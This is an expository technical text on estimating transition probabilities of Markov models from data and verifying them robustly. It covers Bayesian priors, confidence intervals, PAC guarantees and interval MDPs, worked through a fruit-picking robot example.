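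The Markov property allows the engineer to treat each state separately. Because the next state depends only on the present one, every visit to s1 repeats the same experiment, whichever run it belongs to. If the assumption is false, the count combines results from different experiments. Suppose 20 of 80 first tries fail, but 10 of 20 second tries fail because a branch is in the way. The pooled estimate is still 0.30, which is too high for first tries (0.25) and too low for second tries (0.50).

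Rarely visited states take longer to learn. The robot decides whether to retry only after a failed pick, so 100 picks yield about 30 decisions. If a plant cannot restart, an engineer has to learn from a single long run. In *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains*, Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019) proved that the necessary length of such a run depends on how often the rarest state occurs and on the spectral gap, a measure of how quickly the influence of the starting state fades. A system that stays in one region of its states for a long time has a small gap, and even a long log may cover only a few regions.

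### Combining data with earlier knowledge

With only ten recorded picks, an engineer may reasonably trust experience with a similar robot more than the data. Bayesian estimation combines the two. The prior for a single probability is usually a Beta distribution, which the engineer can specify with a best guess p₀ and a strength n₀, the number of observations the guess is worth. After n observations, k of which were the transition in question, the new estimate is

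n₀/(n₀ + n) × p₀ + n/(n₀ + n) × k/n.

This is a weighted average of the guess and the observed frequency. The new distribution is also a Beta distribution, with strength n₀ + n, so the engineer can repeat the update whenever new data arrives. Statisticians call a prior with this property conjugate. In the usual notation, Beta(α, β), the prior has α = n₀p₀ and β = n₀(1 − p₀), and the update adds k to α and n − k to β.

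Suppose the engineer guesses that 20% of picks fail, and the robot actually fails 30% of them:

| Strength of the guess | Estimate after 100 picks | Estimate after 1,000 picks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 20 | 0.283 | 0.298 |
| 200 | 0.233 | 0.283 |

An overconfident guess takes a long time to correct. With b = 0.233, the robot's probability of collecting a fruit in the model is 0.885 instead of 0.861.

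A state with three or more successors needs a Dirichlet distribution, which generalises the Beta and has one number α_j for each successor. The estimate for successor j is (α_j + n_j) / (A + n), where A is the sum of the α's. If the successors were "fruit collected", "pick failed" and "fruit dropped", with prior numbers 7, 2 and 1 and observed counts of 60, 30 and 10, the estimates would be 0.609, 0.291 and 0.100.

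For the rates in a continuous-time chain, Zhao and colleagues use a Gamma prior, which works the same way with time in place of trials. For example, a guess of one fault per 100 hours, trusted as much as 200 hours of observation, counts as two faults in 200 hours. If the system then has five faults in 300 hours, the estimated rate is (2 + 5) / (200 + 300) = 0.014 faults per hour. They describe choosing the guess and its strength as very challenging, because the choice often depends on unknown features of the environment.

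### Priors from records of whole tasks

Gerasimou and Zhao's method, EPIK, derives the priors from what experts can observe directly. In their example, some 200 earlier missions had a success rate of 0.8 and took 4.75 seconds on average, but nobody recorded the energy used. Positioning is known to succeed with probability 0.9, while p12 and p20 are unknown. Parametric model checking gives three formulas with the same denominator, D = 1 − 0.9 × p12 × p20:

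- probability of success = 0.9 × (1 − p12) / D
- expected time = (2.8 + 2.7 × p12) / D
- expected energy = (1.9 + 0.9 × p12) / D

Setting the first formula to 0.8 and the second to 4.75 and solving gives p12 = 0.316 and p20 = 0.811. The third formula then gives an expected energy of 2.84 units, although no one has measured it.

EPIK does this with whole distributions, so that the priors also reflect how sure the experts are. It represents the success rate by a Beta distribution with strength 200, and the time by a Gamma distribution. A genetic algorithm then proposes Beta distributions for p12 and p20, draws samples from them and evaluates the formulas on those samples. It compares the results with the experts' distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the information lost when one distribution is used in place of another. The algorithm keeps every candidate that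 no other beats on both properties. EPIK then computes the unmeasured property, energy use, for each remaining candidate, and a cautious engineer can choose the one with the highest value.

Gerasimou and Zhao evaluated EPIK on the robot and on a currency-trading service, with one, two or three unknown probabilities, and repeated each experiment 30 times. In a controlled test with p20 as the only unknown, EPIK's averages were within 0.004 of the true values. These came from the same model, so the test shows that the search works but not that the model fits a real robot. The fit was close with one unknown (total divergence 0.08) and looser with two or three (about 0.27). Two standard genetic algorithms, NSGA-II and SPEA2, did equally well, and both clearly outperformed a third optimiser, CMA-ES.

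Experts' figures can contradict each other. If p12 is known to be 0.3, a success rate of 0.8 requires p20 = 0.787, but an average time of 4.75 seconds requires p20 = 0.889. Gerasimou and Zhao tested four degrees of conflict and found that the remaining divergence grew with the degree of conflict. With strong conflicts, it also fluctuated from one generation of candidates to the next. They recommend going back to the experts if either symptom appears.

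If p01 is also unknown, the success rate and time are not enough to determine the three probabilities. For example, values of 0.9, 0.316 and 0.811 for p01, p12 and p20 give a success rate of 0.8 and a time of 4.75 seconds, but so do 0.95, 0.323 and 0.639. Gerasimou and Zhao accept this and treat the solutions as a family of admissible priors. They also state that biased expert figures will bias the result.

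Records of whole tasks can give little information about a single transition. Raising p20 from 0.79 to 0.89 raises the success rate only from 0.80 to 0.83. If the other probabilities are known, the success record of 200 missions therefore determines p20 about as precisely as 15 logged retry decisions would. Three priors for p20 that Gerasimou and Zhao report have strengths of 10 to 14. If the robot can log its decisions, a morning of logging may be more useful than eliciting a prior.

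### Transitions missing from the log

If a transition never occurs in the data and the model uses its observed frequency of zero, the checker treats the transition as impossible. It then computes a probability of 0 of reaching any state that the system can reach only through that transition. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with a coin tossed forever. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads has any chance and 0 if it has none, and no finite run of tails can show which.

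Additive smoothing, also called Laplace smoothing, avoids zero estimates by adding a constant α to every count. With k possible successors, the estimate becomes (n_ij + α) / (n_i + kα). This corresponds to a Dirichlet prior that treats all successors as equally likely. The usual choice, α = 1, can be far too large. After 30 visits to a state with three possible successors, a transition that never occurred gets probability 1/33, or about 3%. If that transition is a collision, its probability in the model comes entirely from the smoothing constant.

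Smoothing should also leave impossible transitions at zero. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) adds one only to the counts of transitions that domain rules allow, so a vehicle in its model cannot collide and then arrive at its destination.

The constant can also depend on the data. In their 2020 work on PAC bounds for learned Markov chains, Bazille, Genest, Jegourel and Sun set it to α = n²ε / (10k²m), where n is the number of visits, k is the number of successors, m is the largest count among them and ε is the accepted statistical error. This limits the distortion from smoothing to a tenth of ε. With 30 visits, three successors, a largest count of 20 and ε = 0.05, α is 0.025 and the unseen transition gets a probability of about 0.0008. This value is still an artefact of the formula, and estimating the real probability of an event that was never observed requires other methods.

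### Confidence intervals

An estimate of 0.30 looks the same in a model whether it comes from ten picks or 10,000, but a confidence interval shows the difference. The Clopper-Pearson method is a safe choice for a single probability. For 30 failures in 100 picks, the lower end of its 95% interval is the failure probability at which 30 or more failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the failure probability at which 30 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. Software computes both ends as quantiles of Beta distributions. For k events in n trials and an error probability δ, the lower end is the δ/2 quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1), and the upper end is the 1 − δ/2 quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k).

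| Probability | Data | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, positioning succeeds | 95 of 100 | 0.95 | 0.887 to 0.984 |
| b, a pick fails | 30 of 100 | 0.30 | 0.212 to 0.400 |

The robot meets the grower's requirement of 0.85 only if b is at most 0.329. That limit lies well inside the interval for b, so 100 picks are too few to tell whether the robot meets the requirement. At the same failure rate, bringing the upper end of the interval below 0.329 would take more than 1,000 picks, even if a were known exactly. Model checkers can also use whole intervals in a verification.

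The textbook interval, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, can miss the true probability more often than its confidence level allows. Suppose a component fails 2% of the time and an engineer tests it 50 times. There is a 36% chance that no failure occurs, in which case the formula gives an interval of zero width at 0. A nominal 90% interval therefore misses the true value at least 36% of the time. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) lists several popular intervals with too little coverage for some true values, including the Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals, and reports that many verification tools rely on such methods.

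Other tools use the Okamoto bound, which holds whatever the true value is but gives wider intervals than necessary. With probability 1 − δ, the error is at most √(ln(2/δ) / 2n). For 100 trials and δ = 0.05 this is 0.136, so the interval for a runs from 0.814 to 1, almost twice the width of the Clopper–Pearson interval.

A model with many unknown probabilities needs many intervals, and all of them should be right at once. The standard remedy is to divide the permitted error among them. For the robot's two unknowns, each interval would need 97.5% confidence to give 95% overall. The intervals widen slowly as the number of unknowns grows. With 10,000 unknowns, intervals based on the Okamoto bound are less than twice as wide as for a single unknown.

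Engineers often know that several transitions depend on the same quantity, which lets them narrow the intervals. If two transitions have the same probability, the engineer can pool their counts. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) extends this to transitions that are related but not equal. In its example, a Mars rover communicates over two unreliable satellite channels, and the chance of success at each position is a known mixture of the two unknown reliabilities. Suppose the first reliability is estimated to lie between 0.8 and 0.9, and an equal mixture of both between 0.70 and 0.75. The second reliability must then lie between 0.5 and 0.7, even if the rover has never used that channel alone. On established benchmarks, this method gave substantially tighter estimates than estimating each transition's interval separately.

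### Deciding when to stop collecting data

Kueffner and colleagues show that collecting data until a confidence interval is narrow enough can invalidate its guarantee. A 95% interval contains the true value 95% of the time when the sample size is fixed in advance. An engineer who instead checks the interval after every batch has many chances to stop at one that is narrow enough but wrong. With some types of interval, there are stopping rules under which the final interval is certain to exclude the true value. According to Kueffner and colleagues, most published methods for learning MDPs with PAC guarantees use intervals meant for a fixed sample size but decide when to stop based on the data, which invalidates their correctness proofs.

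The simplest solution is to fix the number of samples beforehand. The Clopper–Pearson interval is widest when half the trials succeed, so an engineer can calculate a sufficient number from that case. Budde and colleagues also describe a two-stage approach, which allots part of the permitted error to a rough first estimate and uses that estimate to calculate how many more samples are needed. Kueffner and colleagues use confidence sequences, which are series of intervals that are all correct at once with the stated probability, however long the series gets. The engineer can therefore check the results as often as desired and stop sampling at any time.

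### How small errors grow

Even a narrow interval around a transition probability can produce a wide interval for the final result. Suppose a working system succeeds with probability 0.001 per step, fails with probability 0.00001 per step, and otherwise stays in the working state. The probability that it eventually fails is 0.00001 / 0.00101 = 0.0099. If an engineer overestimates the per-step failure probability by 0.0001, the result is 0.00011 / 0.00111 = 0.099, ten times as high. The effect is this large because the system spends about 990 steps in the working state on average, and the error applies at each one.

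Bazille and colleagues measure this growth with a conditioning number. For a given target, let S be the set of states from which the system can reach the target but is not certain to, and let C be the smallest probability, over all states in S, that the system leaves S within ℓ steps. If η is the largest total error in the probabilities out of any one state, the error in the probability of reaching the target is less than η × ℓ/C. The conditioning number is the largest value of ℓ/C over all targets.

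In the example, ℓ is 1 and C is 0.00101, so the factor is 990. The engineer's mistake adds 0.0001 to the probability of one transition and subtracts it from another, so η is 0.0002 and the bound is 0.198. This is about twice the actual error of 0.089.

The factor is much smaller for the fruit-picking robot. Its task is least likely to end in one step from s0, where it fails with probability 0.05 and the robot otherwise moves to s1. With ℓ = 1, the factor is therefore 1/0.05 = 20. Within three steps, the task ends in success or failure with probability 0.772 from any of the three working states, which lowers the factor to 3/0.772 = 3.9.

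### PAC guarantees for a learned chain

A PAC guarantee for a learned model means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the value computed from the model is within ε of the real system's value. The amount of data needed depends on how many properties the guarantee must cover.

Bazille and colleagues begin with one fixed property, the probability that a system fails before it returns to its starting state. They prove that, for this property, a chain built from observed frequencies gives exactly the fraction of recorded runs that failed. The same holds for the fruit-picking robot. Suppose a log covers 80 fruits and contains 100 positionings, 20 of them retries after a failed pick. Of the 100 positionings, 95 succeed and lead to a pick, and 25 of those picks fail, so the robot collects 70 fruits. The estimates are a = 95/100, b = 25/95 and c = 20/25. The formula a(1 − b) / (1 − abc) then gives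 0.875, which equals the observed fraction 70/80, so the errors in the three estimates cancel.

The learned chain is therefore as accurate as the simple fraction, and the number of runs needed does not depend on the number of states. For an error of at most 0.02 with 95% confidence, the Okamoto bound requires 4,612 fruits. Bazille and colleagues use a stopping rule by Chen that needs fewer fruits when the estimate is far from one half. With an observed success rate of 0.86, it would stop after about 2,395. Budde and colleagues warn that this rule is only "empirically sound", meaning that it appears to work, but no one has proved it near one half, and elsewhere only a one-sided version has been proved. An engineer who needs a strict guarantee can fix the number of fruits at 4,612 in advance.

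A model is more useful if it is also accurate for properties specified later. Bazille and colleagues prove such a uniform guarantee for computation tree logic (CTL), an older relative of PCTL whose formulas refer to "all paths" or "some path" and contain no probabilities. They bound the error in the probability of any path formula built from CTL, such as "the robot reaches a state from which it can always return to its dock". The guarantee does not cover PCTL, because PCTL formulas can contain probability thresholds. If a formula requires some probability to be above 0, a tiny error can change it from false to true.

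The uniform guarantee requires the engineer to know which transitions are possible, and the number of visits it requires to each state grows with the square of the conditioning number. For an error of 0.05, the single success property needs 423 fruits under Chen's rule. The uniform guarantee needs roughly 400,000 picks with the one-step factor of 20, or 15,000 with the three-step factor of 3.9. For a system that rarely changes state, the requirement becomes impossible to meet in practice. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues found conditioning numbers of 10 million to 100 million in autonomous driving and used the guarantee for one property instead.

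Bazille and colleagues tested five small systems, one of which had 200 states and 40,000 transitions. The uniform guarantee usually took 4.3 to 7 times as many observations as the guarantee for a single property. The exception was a model of nine components that fail and are repaired, where all nine are broken so rarely that learning what happens next took far longer. The guarantee for a single property was conservative. On two of the systems, the learned chain was within the permitted error in 999 and 995 of 1,000 repetitions, when 950 would have been enough.

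No such guarantee can cover all formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL). Suppose the real system is a fair coin and the learned model gives heads a probability of 0.501. LTL can express the property "more than 5,005,000 of the first 10 million tosses are heads", although the formula is enormous. This property has a probability of about 0.1% for the real coin and 99.9% for the model. More data reduces the model's error, but as long as any error remains, a longer formula can still produce a gap this large.

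This result concerns all LTL formulas at once. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) reviews algorithms that learn to satisfy one given LTL formula, many of which need extra knowledge, such as which transitions are possible or a lower bound on the smallest probability. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) shows that this need is unavoidable. If an algorithm has to work in every environment with a reasonable number of samples, it can learn a formula only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the formula holds, as with "reach the dock within 100 steps" but not "eventually reach the dock".

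### Estimating the property directly

An engineer who needs only one number may not need a learned model. Statistical model checking estimates that number from sampled runs of the system or a simulator, in the robot's case by counting the fruits collected. It needs hardly any memory and does not rely on the Markov property. Budde and colleagues report that, in tool competitions that accept PAC results, it easily beats tools that explore every state.

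It has difficulty with properties that have no time limit. A run that has not yet reached the goal might still do so, so the tool needs a rule for when to stop. It can check whether the run has entered a group of states that it cannot leave, but this means storing the states visited. Expected times and costs are even harder to estimate. One run in a million that lasts for a year could dominate the average, and a sample of a thousand runs would probably miss it. Budde and colleagues proved that a sound estimate is possible given certain limits on the model, such as its number of states and smallest probability. The method in the proof is impractical, so they recommend computing guaranteed lower bounds that approach the true value as the sample grows.

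Wang and colleagues asked whether learning a model first gives better answers than statistical model checking in the same time. They gave the learning algorithms only sequences of observations, so the algorithms had to find the states as well as the probabilities. The algorithms arrange the recorded runs in a tree and merge nodes that are followed by similar observations. They have to merge enough nodes that the model does more than repeat the log, but not so many that it loses real differences. Wang and colleagues compared an existing algorithm, AALERGIA, with their own, which uses a genetic algorithm to decide what to merge. They tested on network protocols and other benchmarks with known answers, and on randomly generated chains, giving each method between 30 seconds and 30 minutes.

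Statistical model checking was significantly more accurate than learning a model. Learning worked well for small systems, such as random chains with eight states, but its results could be far off for larger ones. Some results also fluctuated as the amount of data grew, so an engineer would not know which to believe. In a leader election protocol, the true probability of success jumps as the number of rounds increases. The learned model smoothed out the jump and gave wrong answers for three, four and five rounds, while statistical model checking got them right. Both approaches failed on a protocol whose property was very improbable, because no sampled run satisfied it.

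Wang and colleagues found a better case for learning when an engineer cannot restart the system to collect many runs. They learned models of three sensors in a water purification plant from one long record and tested them on data from another day. On average, the models gave the next reading a probability of more than 0.97. However, the readings change slowly, so predicting that each one will match the last would probably also work well. For simulated gene networks with up to 1,024 states, the learned models closely reproduced the long-run probabilities.

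The 2020 results of Bazille and colleagues are more favorable to learning, but for an easier task. They assume that the engineer already knows the states, and they count runs rather than computing time. Under those conditions, learning a chain takes no more runs than statistical model checking of one property, and the engineer can also use the chain for other questions. For example, in the log of 80 fruits, the robot retried after 80% of failed picks. The learned model gives 0.933 for a robot that always retries, without any new runs. The designer can't get this figure by counting fruits in the log, because the robot never worked that way. The figure depends on the Markov property, since it assumes that the additional retries would go as well as the recorded ones.

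An MDP usually has too many possible policies to test each one separately, so most methods with PAC guarantees learn transition probabilities instead. Kueffner and colleagues combined their confidence sequences with a method that updates the bounds state by state as data arrives. On average, they needed a fiftieth as many samples as the best earlier tool. They assume that the engineer knows which transitions are possible and can return the system to its starting state at will. Their algorithm also visits unsafe states to learn about them, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a robot working next to people.

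## Verifying with ranges instead of single probabilities

The recorded trials give a range of 0.887 to 0.984 for the fruit-picking robot's probability of positioning itself, and 0.212 to 0.400 for its probability of failing a pick. An interval Markov chain can include these full ranges instead of only the single estimates 0.95 and 0.30. It gives each transition a lower and an upper bound, and represents every Markov chain whose probabilities lie within those bounds and sum to 1 in each state. An interval MDP extends this to MDPs by bounding the transition probabilities for each action.

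Robust verification checks whether a requirement holds for all of these models, usually by treating the problem as a game. The system picks an action, then an opponent, conventionally called nature, picks the probabilities of the next state from within the ranges. The result is the worst-case probability of success if nature works against the requirement, and the best case if nature helps. The real system's probability lies between the two as long as its transition probabilities lie within their ranges.

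A robust policy is one chosen for its worst case, and it can differ from the policy that looks best on the estimates. Suppose the robot can use an old gripper that succeeds with probability 0.68 to 0.72, or a new one that succeeds with probability 0.60 to 0.85. The new gripper has the higher midpoint, but a robust policy uses the old one until more trials narrow the new one's range.

In this game, nature may pick a different probability each time the robot returns to a state, although the real failure rate presumably stays the same. For interval models, this freedom does not change the probability of reaching a goal. Suilen and colleagues trace the result to Iyengar, who proved it for rewards when the ranges at different states and actions are independent. The worst failure rate for the robot is 0.400 on every visit. If the system cannot observe its exact state, fixed and varying probabilities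 can give different answers.

### The inner step

Robust value iteration makes the same sweeps as ordinary value iteration, except that it chooses probabilities from their ranges before each update. Suppose an action has three possible successors, with current values of 1, 0.5 and 0 and probability ranges of 0.6 to 0.8, 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.05 to 0.2. The tool first gives each successor its lower bound. These add up to 0.75, leaving 0.25 to distribute.

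In the worst case, nature gives as much of the spare probability as possible to the successor with the lowest value. The successor worth 0 gets 0.15, which brings it to its upper bound of 0.2. The remaining 0.10 goes to the successor worth 0.5, which rises to 0.2, and the successor worth 1 stays at 0.6. In the best case, nature starts with the highest value, so the successor worth 1 gets 0.20 and the one worth 0.5 gets the remaining 0.05.

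| Value of successor | Range | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Resulting value | | 0.70 | 0.875 |

Taking the lower bounds of both good successors would give 0.65, which is too pessimistic because it would leave a probability of 0.30 for the successor worth 0, whose upper bound is 0.2.

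The order of the successors can change as their values change, so the tool sorts them again in every sweep, which takes little time because there are only a few. Some other methods for ordinary MDPs are harder to adapt. The natural linear program for the worst case is no longer linear, or even convex, when the probabilities can vary within ranges, although the best case still has a usable linear program. Policy iteration also works with ranges, and Suilen and colleagues report that researchers seem to prefer it because it solves the inner problem fewer times. In 2024 they knew of no large experiment that confirmed this advantage.

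### The verdict on the robot

Each uncertain state of the fruit-picking robot has only two successors, so nature simply picks one end of each range. In the worst case, positioning succeeds with probability 0.887 and picks fail with probability 0.400. Five sweeps from below bring the robot's probability of success to 0.742, and the limit is 0.743. In the best case, with 0.984 and 0.212, the limit is 0.930. (These results use the unrounded ends of the ranges.)

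The point estimate of 0.861 met the grower's requirement of 0.85, but the range from 0.743 to 0.930 leaves the requirement undecided. It would have held for every model within the ranges if the worst case had been at least 0.85, and failed for all of them if the best case had been below 0.85. The uncertainty comes from the data, so more precise arithmetic cannot settle the question.

More trials can settle whether the robot meets the 0.85 threshold, but the estimate is so close to it that, if the success rates stayed the same, the worst case would pass 0.85 only after about 6,000 positionings and 6,000 picks. To look for a better policy, the designer can leave open the decision after a failed pick, which makes the model an interval MDP. The robust policy, which has the highest worst-case probability of success, is to reposition every time. Its probability of success lies between 0.825 and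 0.979, so no policy can guarantee 0.85 on the present data.

### How sure the range is

Each of the two input ranges comes from a method that misses the true value at most 5% of the time. The chance that at least one misses is therefore at most 5% + 5% = 10%, so the range from 0.743 to 0.930 holds with at least 90% confidence. This argument, called the union bound, works even if the errors are not independent.

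To reach a chosen overall confidence, Schnitzer and colleagues divide the permitted error δ among all the transition probabilities. With 10,000 of them and an overall confidence of 95%, each range may miss the true probability only once in 200,000. This makes each range almost twice as wide as a single range with 95% confidence, and the engineer needs about 3.5 times as many visits to each state to return to that width.

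The larger problem is that each state's transition probabilities must be estimated from visits to that state. The Okamoto bound requires about 15,300 trials per branch, or 76 million in total, to estimate 5,000 separate two-way branches to within 0.02 with 95% confidence for all of them together. A real log would have to be longer, because the system visits some states less often than others.

The final range is also wider than its confidence level requires. The worst case assumes that the trials overestimated positioning and underestimated pick failures, both by the largest plausible amount, but independent errors usually cancel in part. A standard approximation that accounts for this puts the robot's probability of success between 0.81 and 0.91 with 90% confidence, a range little more than half as wide. The difference grows with the size of the model. If a result depends equally on 100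 independent estimates, errors that all shift it in the same direction move it ten times as far as independent errors of the same size typically do. However, the approximation can fail for small samples and rare events, while the robust range holds whenever the input ranges do, including for any policy the designer picks afterwards.

### Probabilities with a common cause

Interval models treat the ranges at different states as unrelated, even when the modeller knows that they describe the same thing. Suppose the engineer adds ten battery levels to the fruit-picking model, and the 100 recorded picks are spread evenly over them. For a level with 3 failures in its 10 picks, the 95% range for the failure rate is 0.07 to 0.65, compared with 0.21 to 0.40 before the split. If the battery does not affect picking, the engineer can recover the narrower range by pooling the counts. This is called parameter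 tying, and it also reduces the number of ranges that share the permitted error.

Pooling works only for transitions with exactly the same probability, but other known relations between probabilities can also narrow their ranges. In an example from Schnitzer and colleagues, one transition has an unknown probability θ and another has probability 1 − θ. The data put each between 0.4 and 0.7. Since 1 − θ is at least 0.4, θ is at most 0.6. Likewise, since θ is at least 0.4, 1 − θ is at most 0.6, so both ranges shrink to 0.4 to 0.6.

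Suppose a mission succeeds only if both transitions occur, one after the other:

| What nature may choose | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| Any values from the original ranges | 0.16 to 0.49 |
| Any values from the tightened ranges | 0.16 to 0.36 |
| One θ for the whole model | 0.24 to 0.25 |

Most of the uncertainty in the first row is an artefact of choosing the two probabilities independently. The value 0.16 requires both to be 0.4, which no value of θ allows.

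Requiring one θ throughout gives the best answer, but robust value iteration then no longer works, because it solves a separate small problem at each state and action, and a shared θ links these problems. Researchers call a set of models rectangular if the transition probabilities can be chosen independently, either for each state-action pair or just for each state. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that, in general, this kind of state-by-state computation works only for rectangular sets.

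*Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difficulty of checking reachability requirements depends heavily on how the probabilities may vary. If every probability may deviate separately by up to a fixed amount, checking takes polynomial time. With a fixed number of shared parameters, the problem is in NP ∩ coNP, which also contains turn-based games. With any number of shared parameters, the best known bound is the complexity of deciding whether a statement about polynomial inequalities holds for all real numbers. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2026) gives this as the exact complexity of verifying parametric models with open choices.

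### Tightening the ranges through shared parameters

Schnitzer and colleagues avoid the hard problem by using the shared parameters to narrow the ranges and then letting the probabilities vary independently within them. The modeller has to know how each transition probability depends on the parameters but does not need to know the parameters' values. In the Mars rover example, the formula for each position contains the two unknown channel reliabilities.

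The method first pools the counts of transitions with identical formulas. It then computes a confidence interval for each distinct formula, dividing the permitted error among these formulas rather than among all transitions. An interval from l to u for a formula f constrains the parameters θ to satisfy l ≤ f(θ) ≤ u. The parameter values that satisfy all the constraints form a region, which contains the true values with probability at least 1 − δ. If the formulas are linear, this region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides. If they contain products of parameters, the method uses linear inequalities that enclose the exact region, so the guarantee still holds but the region is somewhat larger.

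Schnitzer and colleagues tested three ways to turn the region back into a model that robust value iteration can solve:

- Nature picks a point of the region separately for each state and action. This is the tightest of the three, but it normally requires a linear program for every state and action in every sweep.
- The tool finds the smallest and largest value of each formula over the region. This takes two linear programs per formula, once, and produces an ordinary interval MDP.
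- The tool finds the smallest and largest value of each parameter and works out the formulas' ranges from those. This needs the fewest linear programs but loses the connections between parameters.

All three enclose the region, so for any policy, the worst case they yield is a valid lower bound with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee depends on the formulas being correct. If the region is empty, no parameter values fit all the data. With correct formulas, this happens with probability at most δ, so an empty region is evidence against the model.

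The tests used 100,000 simulated runs per model and an overall confidence of 99.9%. These are some of the results for working formula by formula, which Schnitzer and colleagues consider the best compromise:

| Model and quantity | States | Pooling only | Time | With shared parameters | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoidance, probability | 294,458 | 0.628 to 0.920 | 688 s | 0.754 to 0.850 | 883 s |
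| Mars rover, probability | 1,749,083 | 0 to 0.877 | 2,169 s | 0.599 to 0.635 | 2,306 s |
| Parallel betting, expected reward | 21,006 | 26.4 to 40.6 | 2.9 s | 31.1 to 32.9 | 6.4 s |

The comparison is fair because the intervals in the "pooling only" column already benefit from parameter tying. On the rover, these intervals could not rule out a success probability of 0. On the largest model of a glider, they put the expected reward between 66 and 35,254, and using the shared parameters narrowed this to between 75.6 and 76. Ranges become this wide when the intervals allow probabilities that make the system very unlikely to leave a loop.

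The other two options were less dependable. Letting nature pick a point at every state and action gave slightly tighter ranges, but it exceeded the two-hour limit on all three rover models. Working parameter by parameter was sometimes worse than using no shared parameters at all. On one model it gave a range of 24–687, where pooling alone gave 39.1–45.4. But it was the only one of the three options to finish on the largest betting model, which has 185,209 distinct formulas, and it narrowed the range there from 13–110 to 25.4–31.7.

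When the current model was also used to choose the policy for collecting data, the models with tighter ranges needed as few as a tenth of the runs to certify the same performance. An engineer who can write down the formulas should therefore do so before running more trials.

### Uncertainty that is not a set of intervals

Intervals put a separate margin around each transition probability. An L1 set instead limits the total difference between the estimated and true distributions at a state and action. Suppose the estimates for three successors worth 1, 0.5 and 0 are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the total difference is at most 0.2. Then at most 0.1 of the probability can move between successors, because each move counts twice, once as a decrease and once as an increase. Moving 0.1 from the best successor to the worst gives the lowest value, 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70, and moving it the other way gives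 the highest, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. This computation is about as easy as the one for intervals, and statistical theory gives the limit on the difference directly from the number of visits. Schnitzer and colleagues' method also accepts L1 sets and ellipsoids, though ellipsoids lead to a harder optimisation problem at each step.

A modeller may know that the system will face one of a few situations. A fruit-picking robot might work either in a pruned orchard or in an overgrown one, each with its own probabilities. A multi-environment MDP contains one complete model for each situation, and the same model applies from the start of a run to the end. The best policy generally needs memory, since the robot can infer from its first picks which orchard it is in.

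Worst-case analysis is sometimes useless. Suilen and colleagues give the example of a drone whose transition probabilities depend on the weather, and which may crash in some storms whatever policy it follows. Engineers can use past weather data to estimate how rare such storms are, and ask instead how likely the drone is to fly safely on a random day. Methods for answering this question sample weather conditions, solve the model for each and derive a PAC guarantee for a new day. The answer also depends on whether the operator sees the weather before choosing a policy or has to choose one policy for all days.

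### When a range includes zero

For some requirements, whether a range includes zero matters more than how wide it is. Suppose a robot searching for its dock has an unknown probability of finding it at each step. If the range is 0.001 to 0.2, the robot will eventually find the dock with probability 1, whichever values in the range apply. If the range is 0 to 0.2, the probability could be 0 at every step, so the worst-case probability of ever finding the dock is 0.

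Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, work out the consequences for all LTL requirements, such as "the robot returns to its dock again and again". They call an interval MDP stable if every transition either is impossible or has a lower bound above zero. Choosing different probabilities within the intervals changes how likely transitions are, but it can remove a transition, and so change which paths exist, only if the model is unstable.

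In an ordinary MDP, a checker combines the model with the requirement's automaton, finds the states from which the system can satisfy the requirement with certainty, and computes the highest probability of reaching one of them. Bahmani and colleagues prove that this also works for stable interval MDPs, except that the last step must also account for nature's choice of probabilities within the intervals. Finding the states uses only the graph, so that step is unchanged.

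The same procedure can give a wrong answer in an unstable model. Bahmani and colleagues construct an example with two actions. With probability 1/3, the first leads to a state where success is certain; otherwise it leads to failure. If the second is chosen, nature can keep sending the system back to where it was, so that it never reaches a state where success is certain. The procedure therefore chooses the first action and reports 1/3. But being sent back forever also satisfies the requirement, so nature cannot cause failure that way. Repeating the second action succeeds with probability at least 2/3.

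Unstable models also require a more demanding kind of automaton. The automata that tools build from LTL formulas often contain guesses, for example that the robot has docked for the last time. Some guessing automata are safe to use with MDPs because a wrong guess can be corrected later. When an opponent can exploit a guess, the automaton must be able to make every guess using only what has already happened. Removing all the guesses achieves this, but it can make the automaton exponentially larger. Searching for a strategy that is certain to succeed takes polynomial time for a stable model with a suitable automaton, but the general problem for an LTL formula takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

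Whether a model is stable depends on how the engineer obtained the ranges. The lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval is above zero if the transition occurred at least once in the data, and exactly zero otherwise. Intervals that subtract a fixed margin, such as those from the Okamoto bound, can reach zero even for transitions that appear in the data. Bahmani and colleagues argue that models from reinforcement learning are naturally stable because every observed transition gets a positive probability. This is true only if the model leaves out every transition that the system has not yet made, and so treats those transitions as impossible.

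Another common remedy is to replace a lower bound of zero with a tiny positive number. Schnitzer and colleagues describe this for cases where the engineer already knows which transitions exist. Without that knowledge, the change can make an event seem certain to happen eventually when this has not been proven. In the dock example, a lower bound of 0.000001 raises the worst-case probability from 0 to 1.

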